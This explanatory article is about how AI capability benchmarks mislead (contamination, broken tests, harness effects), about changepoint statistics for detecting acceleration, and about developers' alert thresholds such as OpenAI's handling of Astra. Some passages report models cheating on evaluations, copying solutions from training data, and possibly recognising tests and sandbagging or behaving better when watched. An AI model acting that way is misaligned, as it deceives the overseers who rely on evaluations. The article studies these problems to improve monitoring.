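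Models can also see a test's answers during training. The 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, an older benchmark, came from public software projects whose code many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the problem never mentioned, and in its written reasoning the model recalled which version of the software had introduced it. Someone monitoring AI who took such successes as evidence of skill would have issued warnings that the models' abilities didn't justify.

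### A curve that was slightly too flat

Some faults arise in the analysis, after the model has finished the test. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting method penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. This matters most for strong models, whose horizons lie near the longest tasks, where there is little data to constrain the curve. Suppose a model completes 65% of four-hour tasks. With a β of 1, its curve falls to 50% at 7.4 hours, but with a β of 0.6 it falls to 50% at 11.2 hours.

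METR (2026) reported on 20 March that removing the penalty had cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Anyone who used the old figures would have warned too much, but the error was small compared with the confidence intervals, which already extended about a factor of two in each direction.

The same post also recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had completed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including some it had failed. This better record lowered the horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper without the occasional failures on easy tasks.

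Random errors in a test's inputs can also bias its results. METR needs to know how long each task takes a person, but when METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Only about 80% of METR's estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest will tend to be ones whose length somebody overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the models that complete them. Correcting for this might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

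### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified could both understate and overstate what a model can do. From the 500 problems, OpenAI picked 138 that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never gave, so many correct programs failed.

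That share of 138 is 82 problems. If nobody could solve those without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could not score much above 84%. The best reported score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Someone monitoring AI might have concluded that progress in programming was levelling off, and so warned too little, when the models were only getting close to the highest score the benchmark allowed. Exposure to the answers also pushed these scores up, and nobody can tell from the scores alone which effect was larger. The audit can't settle this either, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and such a sample is more likely to reveal tests that reject correct answers than tests that accept wrong ones.

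OpenAI told other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers found 249. Many of the tests were too strict or enforced requirements that the prompt had left out, which would lead to missed warnings. Others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass, which would lead to false alarms.

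Even on the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound. The best models had passed 587 tasks (80.3%), so at least 56 of their passes were on tasks that OpenAI considers broken. Lax tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

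The clearest case of a test giving too little warning is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems written by mathematicians and run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Before the correction, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 solved 35.4% of Tier 4, the hardest group. On the corrected version it solved about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Some of the difference may come from how OpenAI and Epoch AI ran the test, but anyone who trusted the first score would have badly underrated the model.

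Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the models' rankings hardly changed, so the errors did little harm to anyone who only wanted to know which model was best. But they could mislead someone who compared an old score with a new one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected Tier 4, more than 50 points above GPT-5.5's old score of 35.4%. When both models were scored on the same version of the test, the gap was about 13 points. The faulty benchmark could therefore lead someone monitoring AI to warn too little about how capable models were and then, after the correction, too much about how fast they were improving.

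### The same model in two set-ups

*Elicitation* is testers' use of prompts, tools or training to bring out what a model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. The effect can be large, as on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize runs it with a *harness*, the software that passes information between a model and the test, and keeps the harness plain so that every company's models face the same conditions.

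OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the plain harness greatly lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long histories, as its own products do, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and anyone can test it on the public games.

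ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's methods for preserving its reasoning. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none".

ARC Prize regards the two scores as measuring different things. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows how well Astra does with the features that OpenAI built for it. The second score matters more for judging what an attacker could do with Astra, since attackers have no reason to choose the worse set-up. Someone monitoring Astra who had only the 62.7% score would have given too weak a warning about that risk.

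The same pair of numbers also produced over-warning. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison, which TNW had itself published, set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% Sol scored with the standard harness. When both models used the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large rise, but readers of the first comparison would have credited the new model with a gain that came partly from the software around it.

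A test can also be easier for the model than the conditions the warning is about, as it was on AISI's Zero Energy network, which was undefended. Anyone monitoring AI who overlooks this difference will warn more than the evidence justifies.

A developer's safeguards can lower a model's test score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when evaluators reached Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface, the model's safeguards refused some of the test questions. Evaluators could pass those questions to an older model or count them as failures. Artificial Analysis recorded the older model taking over on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Either choice fairly measures the product a customer can buy, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* distinguishes that from measuring Fable 5 alone. Someone monitoring the model who mistook refusals for inability would give too little warning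 about what it could do if someone got past the safeguards.

### When the test is too easy

Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, it can't measure further gains. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called its expanded set of tasks "nearly saturated". None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so if two models can both finish almost all of them, METR can hardly tell whether one could also manage a month-long project. For such models, d′ falls towards zero, and the scores are also too low because success on longer tasks isn't counted. A watcher will warn too rarely and may not notice, because a score near the maximum looks precise.

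The obvious remedy is to add harder problems, but long tasks are expensive to build and check. METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 between the first and second versions of its test. This lowered the upper limit for one model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

### How to tell an artefact from a real gain

The easiest check is whether two scores came from the same version of the test and the same set-up. It takes a few minutes and would have caught both the misleading ARC-AGI-3 comparison and the false jump in FrontierMath scores.

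Running a second test costs more, and it only helps if that test doesn't share the first one's faults. SWE-bench Pro was a poor check on SWE-bench Verified because both were built from the histories of software projects, whose tests were never meant for grading AI models. METR did better with Sol. When its own figures proved unusable, it looked at the long-term trend and at the model's scores on other benchmarks, though OpenAI had supplied those scores. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

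A second laboratory can catch errors in how the first one ran a test. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, checked its own set-up by reproducing OpenAI's published SWE-bench Pro scores for GPT-5.4. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its staff found and fixed several faults in the testing software while doing so. Matching OpenAI's scores couldn't have exposed the broken tasks, though, because both laboratories used them.

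Disagreement between laboratories can be just as hard to interpret. According to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, OpenAI reported that an earlier model, o3-mini, solved over 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch measured only 11% with its own set-up. Someone relying on Epoch's figure alone might have warned too little about the model, or too much about what ordinary users could get from it if they had seen only OpenAI's.

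Outside testers also need access, which the developer controls. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says that no conclusions changed as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test, show whether it solved a problem or found the answer somewhere. METR and Cursor read them and caught cheating that the final scores had hidden. Auditing the problems as well takes a lot of labour. Five engineers reviewed each of the 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks that an automated filter had flagged. Even that much review guarantees little, as with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate problems. AI tools now do some of this work, though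 the SWE-bench Pro engineers judged more tasks broken than the AI-assisted review did.

Benchmark owners can also withhold some problems. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them from the withheld group. That is 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of the others, the reverse of what we'd expect if the model had learned the answers. The numbers are very small, however. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same both times, so the results varied considerably even though the scores were identical. Withholding problems also prevents outsiders from checking them for errors.

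Testing a model only on private problems doesn't always show whether training on the answers inflated its score. When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from a few tasks in improving AI software, which the model seems to be unusually good at. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can move the estimate. Training on the public answers could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

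Varying the elicitation is the most direct way to find out how much a score depends on the set-up. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort in each of two harnesses, and the twelve runs cost about $359,000. Few university groups could afford that for one model on one benchmark. A negative result is also inconclusive, because testers who have tried ten set-ups can't be sure that an eleventh wouldn't have worked better.

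### Models that recognise a test

None of these checks deals well with a model that can tell when it is in a test. Such a model might follow the rules more carefully than it would in ordinary use, or show less ability than it has. Either would cause a watcher to warn too little. A second test or a second laboratory might not help, because the model could recognise those tests too.

METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, but this is not evidence that the model hid any ability. Sol cheated fairly openly, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection rather than become better behaved. Telling these apart requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, so METR thinks an ordinary test before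 release cannot do it.

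## Telling a real change in AI progress from noise

Even accurate scores don't rise smoothly. Some new models score above the trend and some below it, so two or three strong ones in a row may mean that progress has sped up, or may be chance. People who monitor AI also recheck the trend whenever a new model appears, which gives them many chances to mistake noise for a real change.

### Looking more than once

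An analyst uses a test that wrongly reports a change 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If she runs it on twenty independent sets of data with no real change, she has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, because the chance of avoiding one in all twenty is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or 36%. The risk is lower if she repeatedly tests one growing series, since each test reuses most of the data from the test before. Twenty evenly spaced tests then carry about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. That is still five times the rate for a single test, and it approaches 100% if she keeps testing indefinitely.

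The *changepoint* is the moment when the process behind the measurements changes, and the *detection delay* is the time from that moment to the alarm. A false-alarm rate is of little use here, because almost any rule with a fixed threshold will eventually raise an alarm even when nothing has changed. Statisticians instead use the *average run length*, which the statistics software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change.

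### Adding up the evidence

Abraham Wald developed the *sequential probability ratio test* while helping the American military inspect munitions during the Second World War. The test keeps a running total of the evidence as data arrive and stops when the total is decisive. Suppose each reading is a model's distance above the expected trend, in standard deviations, and an average of 0 means no change while an average of 1 means faster progress. Each reading multiplies the odds of faster progress by its likelihood ratio, so the test adds up the logarithms of these ratios. A reading of x adds x − 0.5 to the total. If the analyst declares faster progress at +2.94 and no change at −2.94, she will make each kind of error at most about 5% of the time. She will need about six readings on average, compared with eleven for an equally reliable test with a fixed number of readings.

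Wald's test assumes that all the readings come from the same process, whereas progress might speed up halfway through. If the analyst simply kept adding, fifty ordinary readings would drag her total down to about −25, and after a real change it would take another fifty to climb back to zero. The British statistician E. S. Page solved this in 1954 with the cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

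The sum can't fall below zero, so old ordinary readings don't cancel new high ones. The analyst raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. She usually sets k at half the shift she wants to catch, which gives 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation, the same number that Wald's test subtracts. In this invented series, progress speeds up at the seventh reading:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
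|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | **4.3** |

At the third reading, for example, S is 0 + 1.1 − 0.5, or 0.6. With h set to 4, the alarm comes at the twelfth reading, which is the sixth from the faster process. No single reading reaches 2, so an analyst waiting for one striking model would have noticed nothing. The last point at which S was zero also gives a rough date for the change. Here it points to the sixth reading, which is one reading too early.

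The choice of h trades false alarms against delay, as the alert threshold traded them against misses. With k at 0.5, the average run lengths are:

| h | False alarm, watching for rises and falls | False alarm, watching for rises only | Catching a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Every 20 readings | Every 39 | 4 to 5 readings |
| 4 | Every 168 | Every 336 | 8 |
| 5 | Every 465 | Every 931 | 10 |

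Textbooks usually give the figure as 465, as does the online chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, and JMP, another software company, calculates 465.44 and a delay of 10.38. These figures are for a chart that detects both rises and falls. Page's sum as written above detects only rises, so it raises false alarms about half as often.

These are averages, and individual runs vary widely. For a chart that averages 370 readings before a false alarm, SigmaXL reports a median of 255, so half of all false alarms come within 255 readings.

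A Bayesian changepoint method starts with the analyst's estimate of how often changes occur and uses each reading to update the probability that one has already happened. If she thinks there is a 2% chance of a change at each reading, and knows that a change would add one standard deviation to the readings, the twelve readings above raise the probability of a change to 88%. The probability first passes 50% at the ninth reading, three readings before the CUSUM alarm. But if she starts with a 0.2% chance per reading, the same data raise the probability to only 38%. A probability is more useful than an alarm to someone deciding how strongly to respond, but calculating it requires an estimate of how often AI progress changes speed, and there are too few past changes to estimate this reliably. CUSUM needs no such prior, though whoever sets h makes a similar judgement implicitly.

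### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best-known claim of a changepoint in AI concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fitted two straight lines, meeting at a bend, to the scores of the 17 models that raised the record between December 2021 and December 2025. Of the 5,000 dates tried for the bend, 8 April 2024 fitted best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it. The headline figure is a 90% acceleration, though the fitted figure is nearer 85%.

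Trying thousands of dates is a reasonable way to find a bend in a trend, but it can mislead an analyst about whether the bend is real. Suppose she searches the middle 70% of a long series whose true average never changes, picks the date at which the average seems to shift most, and applies an ordinary 5% test as though she had chosen that date in advance. She will find a "significant" shift about 40% of the time. To bring the false-positive rate back to 5%, she should require a shift of about 3 standard errors instead of 2. The same problem arises when someone sees a steep stretch on a chart and starts the trend line there.

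Epoch AI partly allowed for this by treating the date of the bend as an estimated parameter, which penalises the two-line model. The evidence still favoured two lines by a Bayes factor of 5.7. That would move someone who thought a bend as likely as not to 85%, and someone who had given it a one in five chance to 59%. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence. The 90% intervals are also wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend.

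Two lines would also fit better than one if progress had been accelerating gently for years and nothing special had happened in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve, including exponentials and one that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and scored it on how well it predicted the later data, which is a harder test than fitting past data. The index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. A single straight line best described the fourth measure, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual programming problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the suspected change, so the test could easily have missed a change there.

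On the three measures that did accelerate, two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and a steeper, higher one for *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit nearly as well. These alternatives match the past data closely but give vastly different forecasts, so someone can be fairly confident that progress sped up and still have little idea how fast it will be next. The evidence comes mostly from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

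The usual explanation for the bend, the arrival of reasoning models, doesn't quite fit its date. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the bend in METR's series to February or March of that year and points out that several models without built-in reasoning already lie on the faster trend. Epoch AI, using METR's data, put the bend in October. Part of the mismatch may come from fitting the data with two lines that have to meet. If reasoning models brought both a sudden jump and a steeper slope, those lines will meet before the jump. If the slope steepened by 7 points a year, for example, a jump of 3.5 points would make the bend appear six months early.

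### Three doubling times

METR's time horizons show how much depends on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times for the leading models:

| Series starts in | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

People can quote the last row to raise alarm or the first to reassure. The three rows aren't independent measurements, because the models released since 2024 appear in all of them. Either a single speed-up in 2024 or gradual acceleration since 2019 would produce this pattern. The last row isn't necessarily the best estimate of the current trend, because it includes fewer models, so one unusually good model moves the trend line further.

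*METR time horizons now 10x/year*, another LessWrong post, estimates that time horizons are growing tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), up from about threefold before 2024. It forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts) takes a sizeable share of the computing budget. If that is right, anyone who extends the 89-day trend for several years will warn of abilities that arrive much later than predicted.

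As with the corrected FrontierMath scores, a change in the test can make AI progress seem to speed up or slow down. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it adopted new tasks and software. Only the measurement had changed, but the new figure makes progress look about a quarter faster. The full series still mixes the two versions, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the points now fit a straight line slightly less closely.

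### Fewer readings than there seem to be

Run lengths such as 465 assume that each reading is independent of the last, but readings from leading AI models are not. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro both count as new records on Epoch AI's index, yet they came from the same company two months apart and differ by a third of a point. Rival laboratories also copy one another's methods. When readings are correlated, one that is high by chance tends to be followed by several more high ones, and CUSUM adds them up as though each were independent evidence. On a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring readings would cut the time between false alarms from 931 readings to a few dozen.

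Two measures that move together may not be independent evidence of a real change. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a shared measurement artefact might explain the 2024 acceleration in both Epoch AI's index and METR's horizons. Developers train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, and both measures rely heavily on programming tasks. The post also questions whether a 15-point rise near the top of Epoch's index represents as much progress as a 15-point rise lower down. If it doesn't, a steeper line could partly reflect how the index spaces its scores. The acceleration may still be real, but the two results together are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

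The growth rate of a total can also rise while each part grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Suppose one firm earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 1 and grows tenfold. Their total will grow 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The bend in Epoch AI's record may have a similar cause, if a steeper line for reasoning models overtook a flatter one. Progress at the frontier would still have sped up, but only because a new kind of model had arrived, and there would be no reason to expect the line to keep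 bending.

### How long the alarm takes

A delay of ten readings is short in a factory that measures a part every few minutes, but long in AI if each reading is a new leading model. On Epoch AI's list, the tenth model to set a record after 8 April 2024 was GPT-5 Pro, on 7 October 2025, so ten readings took eighteen months. At the average pace of the whole series, they would have taken about two and a half years.

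A lasting speed-up is easier to catch than a fixed shift, because the gap from the old trend keeps growing. The published statistics of Epoch AI's fit imply that scores scatter around the lines by about 2.9 points, and after the bend the record pulled away from the old trend by about 7 points a year. If every new leader had landed exactly on the faster line, a CUSUM with h at 4 would have raised an alarm at the seventh, OpenAI's o3, in April 2025. By then, Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR had already reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. A delay of about a year therefore seems realistic for a change of this size. Even that is optimistic, since an analyst in 2024 would have had to estimate the old trend and its scatter from only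 six earlier record-setters.

The usual settings are also far too cautious for a series this slow. With four new leaders a year, a CUSUM for detecting rises with h at 5 would raise a false alarm about once in 230 years. Few people who worry about AI would accept a longer delay in detection to make false alarms that rare. Setting h at 2 would raise a false alarm roughly every ten years and halve the delay, which seems much better if missing an acceleration would be serious. False alarms would be more frequent than this if the models are correlated.

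A large change can be seen without a long wait or a running sum. In June 2026, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic had announced in April that the model could find such flaws on its own. Some of the jump in disclosures could still have come from organisations searching harder, or with more tools, even if the model's ability had grown no faster than before.

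Slower shifts can take months to confirm. In May 2026 AISI judged that it was too early to tell whether AI's cyber skills had moved onto a faster trend, and by December it was describing an acceleration. The caution in May was reasonable, because a few strong models couldn't have settled the question. But companies could take low-cost precautions, such as patching their systems sooner, without waiting for the answer.

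### What CENTRY proves

Some researchers have tried to prove limits on delay and false alarms for AI monitoring. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a November preprint, describes a monitor for a single deployed AI system, such as an assistant that gives doctors information about medicines. The monitor uses the system's behaviour to estimate hidden levels of risk in the data, the hardware and the model, and it acts when one of these estimates passes a threshold.

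Their result on false alarms covers a system in which nothing has changed. If the limit lies d standard deviations above the normal level, the share of time that the rating spends over it is at most

½ × exp(−d²/2)

For an upper limit of 3 standard deviations, the bound on the share of time is 0.56%. The proof assumes that the estimated level varies around a constant average, with each value equal to a fixed fraction of the last plus new, normally distributed noise. Because the bound is on a share of time, it doesn't directly give the average run length.

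After a lasting change, the expected delay is at most

D / ((1 − a) × m − 0.8 × s)

Here D is the distance from the starting level to the new one, m is how far the new level is above the limit, a is the fraction of each value that carries over to the next, and s is the size of the random movement at each step. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but shrinks m, which lengthens the guaranteed delay.

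The bound can be very loose. Suppose the limit is 3 standard deviations above normal, the new level is 5, and half of each value carries over to the next step. The formula allows a delay of 16 steps, although the average level would cross the limit in two. If 90% carries over, which is closer to the slow-moving risks the monitor is built for, the formula gives no guarantee unless the new level is at least about 6.5 standard deviations above normal.

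The delay result also assumes that the monitor knows the size of the change and uses it correctly from the moment the change happens, which means already knowing much of what it is trying to detect. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that this condition is restrictive and that nobody has tested the framework in experiments on large AI systems. Applying the theorem to AI progress as a whole would be even harder, because the leading laboratories supply only one or two readings, compared with the thousands that an assistant in daily use can supply.

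## How developers and governments set alert thresholds for AI models

A company about to release a model has a few weeks to decide whether the model is dangerous enough to need extra protection, so it can't wait for ten more readings. Most large developers have published policies on how they will decide.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). For each, it sets two *capability thresholds*, "High" and "Critical", which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. A model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. One way for a model to be "Critical" in cybersecurity is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of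 every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

The threshold works as an alarm because crossing it obliges OpenAI to act. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further work until it has specified them. It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

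OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed the threshold. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can declare that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for evidence that takes longer to gather, such as laboratory studies and outside evaluations. OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The decision to raise the alarm therefore rests with people inside the company, which would lose business if they raised it.

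### How able, and how sure

A capability threshold specifies a level of capability, and an alert threshold specifies how sure assessors must be that a model has reached it. Suppose two developers publish the same capability threshold, but one acts only when it is 95% sure that a model has crossed it, and the other acts at 5%. By the earlier rule for the lowest probability that justifies a warning, the first developer acts as though a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss, and the second as though a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

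In the 2025 policy, OpenAI promised only a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, is more explicit. OpenAI explains there that it has treated models as over a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had crossed it, even without direct evidence. It adds that some tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that a high score doesn't show that the model is above it. For example, a model that fails simple questions about growing cells probably can't guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all may still be little use to someone in a laboratory. Once a model does well on such tests, the developer has no proof that it is either dangerous or safe, so the decision depends on the alert threshold.

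OpenAI first used the looser standard publicly in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users. It rated the system High in biology and chemistry while conceding that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the resulting safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious requests to experts. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI then gave GPT-5 the same rating for the same reason.

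OpenAI doesn't apply the looser standard to every strong model. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* described GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. In February 2026 OpenAI rated the successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, High because it "cannot rule out" that the model was capable enough. OpenAI's doubts became large enough to act on somewhere between the two models, but "cannot rule out" doesn't specify how much doubt is enough. No test rules anything out completely, so outsiders need a number to check whether a developer is applying the phrase consistently.

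### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to "we now believe"

OpenAI raised the alarm about GPT-6 Astra first and gathered stronger evidence afterwards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring its reasoning for risky actions. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra had reached the Critical level.

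As evidence, OpenAI cited Astra's score of 100% on ExploitBench in the announcement on 1 September. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two undisclosed flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system.

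If OpenAI had waited for this evidence, it would have spent those 25 days developing Astra under weaker controls. OpenAI later judged the August alarm to be a hit. An outsider's judgement would carry more weight, since OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and assessed the result, but AISI's Zero Energy test in December supports the same conclusion.

The precautions also burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may mistake legitimate work for misuse, even when it has nothing to do with cybersecurity. Some users can review the flagged action and continue, but for customers who use the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. If Astra had turned out to be below Critical, much of this disruption to those customers would have been unnecessary.

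A precautionary rating is also hard to withdraw. To lift it, the developer must show that a new model lacks the dangerous ability, which gets harder as models improve. By February 2026, OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Once every new model has the rating, outsiders can't use it to tell which models are more dangerous, though it still triggers safeguards inside the company.

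### Testing the biology alarm in a laboratory

When OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent its High rating, a randomised trial of AI help in biology was already under way. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants received no instruction in the methods. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

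Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant when everyone was counted. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

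Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (AI lowers the chance) to 2.62. The table uses this estimate to show how the two kinds of threshold interact. Its first probability comes from Hong and colleagues, and the others are approximations that assume the logarithm of the effect is normally distributed.

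| Capability threshold: AI multiplies success by more than | Probability that the models crossed it | Alarm if 95% sure? | Alarm if 5% sure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any help at all) | 85.5% | No | Yes |
| 1.5 | 41% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 13% | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1% | No | No |

Given the same measurements, an assessor who required 95% certainty would not raise the alarm in any row, while one who required only 5% would raise it for any capability threshold up to about 2.4. OpenAI defines its threshold as "meaningful" help and doesn't specify a multiple, so the trial results can't establish which row applies.

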